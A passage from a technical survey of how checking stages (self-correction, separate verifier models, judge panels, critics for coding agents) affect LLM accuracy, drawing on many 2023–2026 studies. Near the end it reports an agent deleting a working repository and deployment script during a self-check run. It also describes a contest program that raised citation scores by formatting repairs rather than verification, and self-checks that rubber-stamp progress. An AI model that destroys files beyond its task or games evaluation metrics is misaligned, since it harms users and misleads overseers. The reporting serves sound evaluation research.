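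Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues released later that year, targets factual errors. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them and revises the draft where the answers contradict it. In the more effective versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft. A model that rereads a draft that says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933 may repeat the error, but it may correctly answer 1937 when it sees only the question. On short biographies, the method raised the share of stated facts that Wikipedia supported from 56 to 71 percent, though the revised biographies contained fewer facts.

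Answering separately helps only if the model knows the right date. A model that has learned the wrong date will give it both times, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also from 2023, tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and their accuracy often fell. In its GPT-4 experiment, a review reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183. Some earlier successes had relied on an answer key to determine when the model should stop revising, which isn't available in a product.

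Newer results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) reports on 29 open models that revised their own answers without new evidence, in tests of reading comprehension, school maths, and cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on reading comprehension.

The largest gain on the maths test came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent. It corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 right ones, or 19 percent of those it had first got right. Meta had reported about 84 percent for this model on the same test, so something other than ability, such as a short limit on output, probably lowered the first score. As with the break-even rate for a checking stage, a model that started out mostly right would lose accuracy if it corrected and spoiled answers at these same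 rates.

The wording of the instruction matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same reading-comprehension answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while a forceful push to switch answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

A team could revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, accuracy was 80.8 percent with no revision, 72.3 percent with revision every time and 86.0 percent with the classifier. But on the cause-and-effect test, another model rose from 56 to 84 percent when it always revised and did not improve with the classifier. These results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were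 always separate from those used for tuning.

Finding errors seems harder than fixing them. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models reason in separate steps, find their first wrong step and resume from the step before it. When the researchers used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, the procedure gave a lift of 15 to 31 percent. When the models had to judge their own answers, they corrected 10.8 percent of the wrong ones and made 3.9 percent of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the procedure raises accuracy only if more than about 27 percent of the first answers are wrong.

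Samanta and colleagues also tried a check in the style of Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answered its own questions without seeing its earlier response. This check detected 59 percent of wrong answers, compared with 55 percent when the model could see the response, and it raised no more false alarms. Hiding the response therefore still helps, but the check missed about four in ten wrong answers.

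Self-checks missed more on longer tasks. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested two models with about 70 billion parameters on problems such as fixing software, planning household chores and answering questions about financial tables. Every three steps, the models went through a five-point checklist about their own progress. Huang examined 100 of these checks, and 90 contained only a stock statement that everything was on track. The checklist changed one answer in 120 runs, and the models did no better with it than without it in any of the six subjects.

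Huang then compared several kinds of check in which a language model judged the answers. With every kind, the models accepted at least 76 percent of wrong answers. On 300 problems, Self-Refine averaged 13.4 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for a single attempt. Reflexion, which retries a task after feedback from its environment, averaged 19.2 percent. The models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026, and newer ones may catch more wrong answers.

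### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged solutions as correct or incorrect, without access to a search engine. The benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two levels of school mathematics, common sense and three sets of exam questions.

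The researchers assumed a system that discards a rejected answer and asks the solver to try again until the checker accepts one. They defined the benefit as:

verifier gain = accuracy of accepted answers − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. One checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 82 percent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60 percent. A more lenient checker accepts 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so only 64 percent of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 4 points.

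Verifier gain is more informative than the checker's accuracy, because a checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero no matter how good the solver is. The measure assumes unlimited attempts, but when Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairings of 12 models with up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted which pairings would improve most.

A checker's false alarms do less harm under this measure than they would when revising a report, because here they lead only to another attempt, whereas during revision they can turn a true claim into a false one.

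Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Models that solved problems more accurately did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to accept a wrong answer from themselves or another model in their family, and slightly less likely to accept one from a different family.

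Similar reasoning appears to make checkers accept more wrong answers. Lu and colleagues measured how similar the written solutions of 12 models were. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted, even when the two models came from different families. A team should therefore compare two models' outputs before assuming that models from different families will make different mistakes.

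Training models to reason widened the gap. It raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35 points and made them much better at checking solutions from other model families, but it reduced the gain from checking their own. These models may already do most of that checking while they solve a problem, so a second pass would mostly repeat it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

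A count of checking phrases is weak evidence that the checks found anything. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 85 to 95 percent of such checks in four models' solutions to mathematics problems only confirmed the earlier step. When the researchers used past results to skip checks unlikely to help, the models used up to 20.3 percent fewer tokens with similar accuracy. The few useful checks may already have removed the errors the model can recognise, leaving those it treats as correct.

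Checkers helped most with mathematics and logic, where a model can test a proposed answer without finding it. A person can confirm that a completed Sudoku follows the rules, for example, even if they couldn't have solved it. The gains were smaller for questions of fact, where checking takes much the same knowledge as answering. A model that doesn't know when a bridge opened can't recognise the right date by thinking for longer.

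### When two checkers miss the same claims

The benefit of adding a second checker depends on how often it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each detect 60 percent of false claims, and the system flags a claim when either checker does. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a false claim 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, so together they catch 84 percent. If they always miss the same claims, together they still catch only 60 percent.

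For cases in between, let q be the share of false claims that each checker misses and φ the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

The same reasoning applies to false alarms:

| Correlation | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 84% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 15% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 60% | 10% |

A correlation near 0.4 between two models' errors is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to deciding whether a source supports a claim. The labels came from the majority of 100 people, and the correlation averaged 0.39 across pairs of models.

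The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges provide fewer independent votes the more correlated they are, from nine votes with no correlation down to one with full correlation. At a correlation of 0.39, they provide about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 2.6. A team needs to make the same adjustment for correlation when it samples many claims from one report.

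The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two similar datasets, it did worse than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the labels are debatable because people disagreed about them too, but a test with fixed right answers gave a similar result, with the panel amounting to 2.0 effective votes.

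Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. This fits what Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

These results can be reconciled with the advantage that Lu and colleagues found for checkers from another family, because the two studies measured different things. In Kohli's test, the judges read sentences that none of them had written, so no judge could favour its own reasoning. A checker from another family can avoid the generator's bias towards its own work and still fail on the same difficult claims as every other checker.

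Some of the shared failure may reflect how hard the questions are. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared models on 27,842 questions and found a typical agreement of 0.498 beyond chance. After adjusting for question difficulty, Zinner found a typical correlation of −0.018. In Kohli's study, however, difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

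The two adjustments probably explain much of the disagreement. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, while Zinner estimated it statistically from the models' own results. If every model has learned the same false date, Zinner's method treats the question as hard and removes the shared error from the correlation. A team with two checkers would still miss the false date, whichever adjustment is used.

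### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newer models still share blind spots. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a paper that a scientific conference had rejected. Nine AI adjudicators read reviews of it written by other AI systems, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it.

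*Second Opinions or Echoes?* by Wei and colleagues (2026) covers 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, reviewed each paper. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Together, the eight models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

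Discussion made the models agree more with each other but did not bring their scores closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including more varied models, a list of missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The nine adjudicators unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read human reviews. Conference decisions are an imperfect standard, since reviewers sometimes reject good papers. The comparison also favored human reviews because the conference had used them to make its decisions. The count of missed weaknesses did not account for problems that only the models had found.

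### A different model or new evidence

When a team replaces a self-check with a separate fact-checking agent, it often both switches to a different model and lets the checker search for evidence that the generator didn't have. Either change could explain an improvement.

When a different model checks an answer without new evidence, much of the benefit may come from its being a better model. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Mistral reviewed solutions by the weaker Llama 3.2 and raised accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Mistral had scored 83.8 percent on its own, so having it solve the problems would have given nearly the same result. A fair comparison therefore includes the checking model's accuracy when it answers alone.

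A model may check its own work as well as another model would if it has the evidence. Selvam and Ghosh found almost no difference between the two when judges could read the original passage. In the study of speech transcripts, models did much less damage to correct drafts when they had the audio. The adjudicator results also support this, since the nine models stayed the same and only the reviews they read changed.

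Zinner predicted that giving models different routes to evidence would reduce shared failures more than replacing a model would, but the prediction failed in two separate tests. Each replacement changed the company that made the model and several other parts of the setup, so the tests don't show which change helped. They do show that using a different source of evidence doesn't always help more than replacing a model.

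A team can separate the two causes by running four checkers on the same saved drafts. Suppose they detect the following shares of false claims, at equal false-alarm rates:

| Checker | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the generator | 30% | 60% |
| Different model | 38% | 64% |

A team that compared only self-checking without search and a different model with search would see a 34-point rise and might credit the new model. In this example, search adds 26 to 30 points and the different model only 4 to 8, so the team could keep its existing model, pay for the searches and lose little. It would still need the equal-compute control to show that a separate checker was necessary.

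## Measured effects on research reports and other long texts

Several teams have tested how adding a checking stage affects a system that writes long texts. They rarely gave the unchecked version the same budget, so some of the gains may come from extra searching or a second round of editing.

### A second model in Microsoft's Researcher

In March 2026, Microsoft added a review feature called Critique to Researcher, the agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes research reports. According to Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), one model plans the task, searches and writes a draft. A second model checks the draft for weak sources, gaps in the answer and key claims without a precise citation, and writes the final version. The product uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

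Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark that academic researchers and the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2026. Its 100 research tasks are based on anonymised requests from real users and cover ten domains, including medicine, technology and law. Each task has its own rubric for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality. Microsoft ran every task five times and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grade the reports.

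Microsoft's headline result is a lead of 7.0 points (standard error 1.9) over Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also gives the lead as 13.88 percent, so the two scores must be near 57 and 50. It took Perplexity's score from the DRACO paper. The comparison is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the products also differ in their models, search tools and instructions.

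Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model Researcher is more useful. Adding the reviewer raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, all statistically significant gains. Citation quality also improved, mostly because the reviewer made better use of the sources the system had already found. The reviewer therefore seems to work as a general editor at least as much as a fact-checker.

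Even the gain in factual accuracy may not mean fewer false statements. If a rubric awards points for including correct facts, a reviewer can raise the score by adding a missing fact without correcting any errors. Microsoft would have to count the false claims before and after the review to find out.

Using GPT-5.2 as the judge is another weakness. If an OpenAI model wrote the final version, self-preference could explain part of the gain, although GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper.

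Critique made a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" questions (p = 0.16), where results varied widely. The domains average only ten tasks each, so the test could easily have missed a real gain. The reviewer also may not be able to help much when the first model has failed to find the one document that matters.

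The most important control missing from Microsoft's test is a second pass by the same model. Checkers from a different model family did better on short problems, but without that control, the test can't show whether the advantage carries over to reports. The announcement also gives no cost figures.

### Citations with and without a verifier

In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect by removing the verifier from PTAH, their system for writing illustrated research reports. In PTAH, a planner writes an outline, several researchers collect evidence for its sections and a writer composes the report. The verifier checks the work at each stage and can send a researcher back for more evidence. It uses the same model as the planner and researchers, Qwen3-32B, along with some rules in code.

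The test used DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. The table also includes WebThinker, a simpler research agent that ran on the same model:

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTAH | 87.5% | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| PTAH without the verifier | 30.3% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| WebThinker | 60.7% | 2.3 | 5.9 |

Without the verifier, PTAH finished only 68 of the 100 tasks. Fourteen stopped during planning because of parsing errors, repetitive output or incorrect tool calls, and 18 failed during research. The verifier was therefore partly catching malformed output rather than factual errors. The 68 finished tasks were probably easier than the rest, so the 30.3 percent may be too high.

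The verifier also led PTAH to search two and a half times as often. The full system produced about 0.75 supported citations per search and the version without a verifier about 0.93, so extra searching alone could explain why the full system's reports had more supported citations. It is less likely to explain why they had so few unsupported ones. The figures imply roughly 11 citations per report with the verifier, of which one or two were unsupported, and 16 without it, of which 11 were unsupported. Testing a version with 12.8 searches per task and no verifier would separate the effect of extra searching from that of verification.

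PTAH without its verifier was also much worse than WebThinker, even though both made about the same number of searches. Its designers may have relied on the verifier to correct the other agents' errors, in which case nobody would have built the system without it. The full system's citation accuracy is 57 points higher than that of the version without the verifier, but only 27 points higher than WebThinker's. Zhang and colleagues found that the simpler agents often invented links, and a few lines of code that open every link would catch many of those.

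The two systems were almost equal in overall quality, with PTAH scoring 45.16 and WebThinker 45.00. The judge, another Qwen model, checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

Some citation scores can rise without any checking. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a program entered in a contest for writing fact-checking articles from supplied sources. The program repaired badly formatted citations and added a sentence listing the sources that had little or no usable text. It scored 0.902 for covering the supplied evidence, compared with 0.329 for the organisers' baseline, while its other scores were similar to the baseline's. Truong and Tian say the repairs and the added sentence aim to improve the automatic scores and do not verify that a source supports a sentence.

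### Checking whether one text follows from another

VeriCite answers questions from five retrieved passages. It drafts an answer, separately extracts evidence from each passage, and then merges the results. Before the merge, an entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, deletes statements that the cited passages do not support. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran VeriCite with only this check switched off, which makes their experiment easier to interpret than PTAH's.

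On 948 ambiguous factual questions, removing the check from a system running on Llama 3 8B changed answer correctness from 41.63 to 41.59. The citation score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 77.7 to 68.9.

The measure of correctness counts how many of the expected answers appear in the text, regardless of what else it says, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. An answer that gave both 1933 and 1937 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened would get full marks, and deleting the wrong year would not raise its score. The result is better evidence that the check deleted few correct answers than that it left false ones in place.

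The citation score, by contrast, probably shows a larger gain than human grades would, because it comes from an automatic entailment test much like the one the checker uses. The checker therefore removes the statements that would fail the scoring test.

Qian and colleagues also tried other checkers on 200 of the questions. The citation score was 73.0 when Llama 3 8B checked its own statements and 80.1 when the entailment model checked them. Using DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, as the checker gave a score of 79.2 and cost much more to run.

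VeriCite did worse on how and why questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". With all five generators tested, its answers covered less of the expected content than those of the stronger baselines. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 10.6 for coverage, compared with 12.8 for answering directly from the passages. But its citation scores beat the best baseline by an average of 11.4 points. The researchers tested VeriCite without the check only on the factual questions, so it isn't clear whether the check or another step caused the loss of content.

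Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, tested a similar check in a system that writes long documents from confidential files, using models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. If the retrieved passages support fewer than 80 percent of a section's claims, the system searches again for evidence for the unsupported claims and rewrites the section, up to three times.

Singh ran the system with and without the checker on books, financial reports and court documents, and scored the text's agreement with its sources using two automatic metrics, AlignScore and SummaC. On financial reports, the checker raised AlignScore from 74.2 to 78.5 and SummaC from 42.8 to 48.7. AlignScore rose by 3.4 points on books and 4.6 on court documents. When GPT-4o judged the writing as a whole, it chose the checked versions only slightly more often.

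SummaC measures entailment, so the system was again revising its text to pass a test similar to the one used to grade it. The checked version also received new evidence and extra rounds of writing. An unchecked version with the same passages and the same number of rewrites might have narrowed the gap.

When Singh set a stricter threshold, requiring support for 90 percent of claims, the checker rejected valid statements about court cases because their legal wording did not appear in the retrieved passages. These errors caused unnecessary rewrites, some of which made the text less fluent.

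### Repairs that lose good sources

A checker can remove useful citations while making the remaining ones more reliable. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured both effects in a research agent that runs on a laptop with a 4-billion-parameter generator, which is very small by current standards.

Chaganti built 63 tasks from recent papers on machine learning and language technology. For each task, the agent received a paper's title and abstract as its question and wrote a short report with citations. The sources each paper cited, about 18 per task, served as the list of sources a good report should use. All of these sources were in the agent's library of 1,062 documents.

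After the agent had written a draft, Chaganti tried three repairs: deleting unsupported claims, rewriting weak ones, or attaching different citations to them. The combined score multiplies the share of cited claims that their sources support by the share of listed papers that the report cites:

| Version | Cited claims supported | Listed papers cited | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 0.168 |
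| Unsupported claims deleted | 68.9% | 26.7% | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 0.197 |
| Citations reattached | 67.2% | 27.5% | 0.185 |

All three repairs made the cited claims much better supported, but the reports lost 22 to 31 percent of the listed papers that the drafts had cited. Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the draft on the combined score. However, the scores were slightly higher after each repair, by 0.016 to 0.029, and without a significance test it is hard to know whether these differences reflect a real gain.

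Showing the generator more of each source before it wrote avoided this trade-off. In separate runs with longer reports, Chaganti increased the excerpt from 400 to 1,500 characters per source. The share of supported claims rose from 44.6 to 58.1 percent, while the share of listed papers cited stayed near 40 percent. The combined score rose from 0.179 to 0.222. The agent wrote about 235 more tokens per report but still finished a task in around 45 seconds.

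The repairs produced a higher share of supported claims than the longer excerpts did, so the better choice depends on whether a reader minds missing sources more than unsupported claims. The repaired drafts were based on very short excerpts. A generator given longer excerpts would leave fewer errors to repair, but nobody has yet tested the two changes together on this agent.

The grading was more careful than in many such studies because the model that scored the reports came from a different family than the one that guided the repairs. But a second automatic judge agreed with the first on only 74.9 percent of claims, and no person labelled a sample to show which judge was right. The agent also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much its reports would vary between runs.

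### Correcting a draft or searching before writing

Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, tested how much correction helps when the generator has already seen the checker's evidence. RAC, short for Retrieval Augmented Correction, splits a text into single facts, compares them with retrieved documents and rewrites the text. The researchers ran it on short biographies, both when the generator wrote from memory and when it had search results. They scored the biographies with FActScore, the share of stated facts that Wikipedia supports:

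| Generator | From memory | From memory, then corrected | With search results | With search results, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

Correction raised Llama 2's score by 31 points when the model wrote from memory. Giving it the search results before it wrote raised the score by 41 points, and correcting that draft added only 1.3 more. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so most of the gains in the last column could be due to chance. For the smaller models, nearly all the benefit came from having the documents, and having them before writing helped more.

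GPT-4o was an exception. Its biographies were most accurate when it wrote from memory and RAC then corrected them, scoring 2 points higher than when it wrote with search results. A team with a strong generator should therefore test both arrangements.

On LongFact, a test with longer answers on many subjects, correction raised GPT-4o's score from 71.9 to 73.6 without search results and from 82.9 to 83.0 with them. Li and Flanigan used only 100 questions, and the margins of error were between 7 and 12 points, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or loss.

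Older correction methods sometimes lowered scores substantially when Li and Flanigan reran them with the same documents and models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had search results, RARR lowered its score on biographies from 93.4 to 85.5. Another method, CRITIC, lowered GPT-4o's score on LongFact from 82.9 to 50.8. RAC also introduced new errors when it tried to correct every fact in a good draft. With search results, it therefore changes only facts that the documents contradict and keeps those they don't mention, which is roughly what the break-even calculation implies for a good generator.

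EVER, an older method that corrects each sentence separately, did improve drafts that were already strong. When GPT-4o wrote biographies using search results, EVER raised their score from 92.7 to 96.5. The tested version took 98 times as long as writing without correction and used 13 times as many tokens, while RAC took 3.9 times as long and used three times as many tokens. EVER might suit a medical summary that can wait an hour, but it would be impractical in a chatbot.

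### A test with answer keys

*LEAF* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problems of automatic judges by using medical questions with known answers. Llama 3 70B answered each question and explained its reasoning. A checker running on a different model, Qwen2-72B, then searched a medical library three times for each statement. If any statement failed, Llama answered again using the documents the checker had found.

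Across five sets of questions, Llama averaged 74.2 percent from memory, 75.7 percent with ordinary retrieval (using the question as the search query), and 79.7 percent with the check.

The results for MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, show that a rather inaccurate checker can still help. Llama first got 936 questions right. The checker flagged 227 of the 337 wrong answers (a detection rate of 67 percent) and 230 of the right ones (a false-alarm rate of 25 percent). Just over half of the flagged answers were already correct.

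Accuracy still rose from 73.5 to 77.5 percent, a gain of about 51 correct answers. If the system kept every answer that passed the check, Llama must have got about 281 of the 457 flagged questions right on its second attempt, compared with 230 on its first. When the checker flagged a correct answer by mistake, Llama could give the same answer again. The checker also accepted 110 wrong answers, so accuracy would have reached only 91 percent even if every second attempt had been correct.

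The gain over ordinary retrieval may partly reflect a weak baseline. Llama was less accurate with ordinary retrieval than when answering from memory on three of the five sets. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, ordinary retrieval helped a lot, and adding the check raised the score only from 87.7 to 87.9 percent. The checked system also made more searches and used different queries. Giving the same searches to a version that never judged its own answers would show whether the gain came from the judgments or only from the documents.

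Tran and colleagues count an average of three model calls and 1,051 generated tokens per question, compared with one call and 467 tokens for ordinary retrieval. These figures probably leave out much of the checking, which takes several calls per statement. Unlike an exam question, which has one final answer, a long report contains many claims, so a second attempt could fix one and spoil another.

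### Improving the generator instead

A team can also use a checker to train its generator instead of checking every output. Tran and colleagues had the smaller Llama 3 8B write five answers to each medical question, then trained the model on the answers that passed the check. Its average accuracy, measured against the answer keys, rose from 62.7 to 67.5 percent without a checker running after training. The training questions came from the same five collections as the test questions, so the gain might be smaller in another field.

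Their best-known result needs more caution. They report that factuality improved by 83 percent, from 0.438 to 0.803, at a healthcare company with 208 private documents. The score had already reached 0.754 after the model trained on the documents and on sample questions. Training on answers ranked by the checker added the last 0.049, or about 13 percent of the total gain. The same checker also produced the factuality scores, so this final stage trained the model to give answers that the checker would score highly.

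In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own reasoning before answering, a method they call calibration-aware generation. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and writes an answer based mainly on the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers checked steps against web search results with VERISCORE. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to remove or soften content from unreliable steps.

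On five tests of long answers, the average score rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The score combines accuracy with the number of supported claims, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer. Much of Llama's gain came from learning to write more cautious answers, since it averaged 67.8 when the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers without the reliability labels.

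The training still helped when the models had search results, but by less. On two of the tests, with search results supplied both before and after training, Llama's average rose from 75.2 to 84.8 and Qwen3-14B's from 84.7 to 87.4. Qwen3-14B gained 8.6 points without search and 2.7 with it, so a team whose generator already searches well should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

The trained Qwen3 models also took 21 to 37 percent less time to write their answers, because the answers were 56 to 63 percent shorter. Some correct detail may have been lost along with the errors. The grading would not have penalised every such loss, because supported claims beyond a set number add nothing to an answer's score.

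VERISCORE supplied the training labels and also used GPT-5 to grade the final answers. GPT-5 had rewritten the training answers too, so the models may have learned patterns that this grader scores highly. The trained models also did better on two question-answering tests that were not part of the training method, so the gain is less likely to be entirely an artefact.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of training but not with a checker that revises finished answers. Training and checking also fail in different ways. A model trained to leave out doubtful claims can't detect that a rule changed last week, but a checker with a search tool might find the change. Training suits a product that writes thousands of similar reports better, because the team pays for the checking once instead of for every report.

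Choosing a stronger generator is simpler than either approach if the team's data can leave its computers. In Singh's tests on financial reports, GPT-4o scored 78.8 on AlignScore without a checker, while the small local model scored 78.5 with one.

### The results side by side

The scores below come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows. The baselines for correction after search and for the medical exams already included retrieval.

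| Experiment | What the team added | What changed | How the team graded it | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gauravanand | Second model that reviews and rewrites | Factual accuracy +2.6 points, presentation +3.0, breadth +3.3 | GPT-5.2 with rubrics | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verifier at each stage | Citation accuracy from 30.3% to 87.5% | Qwen model judge | No, 2.5 times as many searches |
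| Qian and colleagues | Deletion of unsupported statements | Citation score from 68.9 to 77.7, correctness unchanged | Matching of expected answers, automatic entailment test | No, but only the checking calls differed |
| Singh | Check, new evidence and up to three rewrites | AlignScore on financial reports from 74.2 to 78.5 | Automatic consistency score | No |
| Chaganti | Three kinds of repair after drafting | Supported claims from 44% to 66–69%, listed papers cited from 39% to 27–30% | Entailment model | No |
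| Chaganti | Longer excerpts before drafting | Supported claims from 45% to 58%, listed papers cited about the same | Entailment model | No, more reading and about 235 more output tokens |
| Li and Flanigan | Correction after writing with search results | FActScore from 90.2 to 91.5 (Llama 2 7B) and from 92.7 to 92.9 (GPT-4o) | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | No, three times as many tokens |
| Tran and colleagues | Check, then a second answer | Exam accuracy from 75.7% to 79.7% | Answer keys | No, more than twice as many tokens |
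| Luo and colleagues | Training to leave out doubtful claims | Average score from 61.5 to 71.8 (Llama 3.1 8B) and from 67.5 to 73.1 (Qwen3-14B) | VERISCORE with GPT-5 | No, extra training but shorter answers |

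## Measured effects on code and mathematics

Code and mathematics give cleaner evidence than long texts. Many of the experiments on long texts used an automatic grader that worked much like the checker, so a higher score did not always mean a more accurate text. In code and mathematics, a test suite can run a program and compare its output with the right one, a proof checker can check every step of a formal proof, and many problems have a known answer. None of these methods relies on a language model, so the grading does not repeat the generator's mistakes.

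The checker can also run the work instead of only reading it. Suppose an agent writes a function that counts the days between two dates. A model that reads the code may decide that it looks right, which is a judged check. The model could instead do an executable check by running the function on 28 February and 1 March 2024. If the result is 1 instead of 2, the function ignores leap years. The model still has to think of testing a leap year and know the right answer, but the agent that wrote the function can confirm the failure by running the same case.

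### Seventeen designs for checking a coding agent

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of building checks into a coding agent's harness. They tested seven models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model had three attempts at each task, and automatic graders scored the results. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the software bugs.

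The designs intervene at four points in the agent's work:

| Point of intervention | Designs | Who checks | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Cost relative to no added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | The agent | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | The agent | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
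| Gate when the agent tries to finish | 8 | The agent | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76× |
| Review of the finished work | 4 | A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× on Terminal-Bench, 1.00–1.04× on SWE-bench Verified |

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model than most of those it reviewed. It started with a fresh context, read the task and the agent's changes, and ran its own checks in the agent's workspace. In two of the four designs, it also read the full record of the agent's work. It could not change the work, so it sent its findings back to the agent for repair.

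In two tasks, the critic found errors by trying cases that the agents' own tests had not covered. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed it. Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own comparisons all passed. The critic tried a transaction that took a balance below zero, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record format leaves out. Qwen3.7-Max then reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the final tests.

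Instructions to self-check lowered the score in 9 of 28 combinations of design, model and benchmark, while the critic lowered it in 5 of 56. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench when the instruction was in the user's message. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a working repository, including a deployment script, to prepare for another test. It then failed a task that it had passed without the instruction. A critic that cannot edit files is less likely to cause this kind of damage, though the agent can still make a bad repair afterwards.

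The gains varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from the critic and MiniMax-M2.5 gained 6.9 to 13.8. Across the other five models, the four critic designs added an average of only 0.7 to 3.0 points. A team should therefore test a critic on its own model before relying on the average gains.

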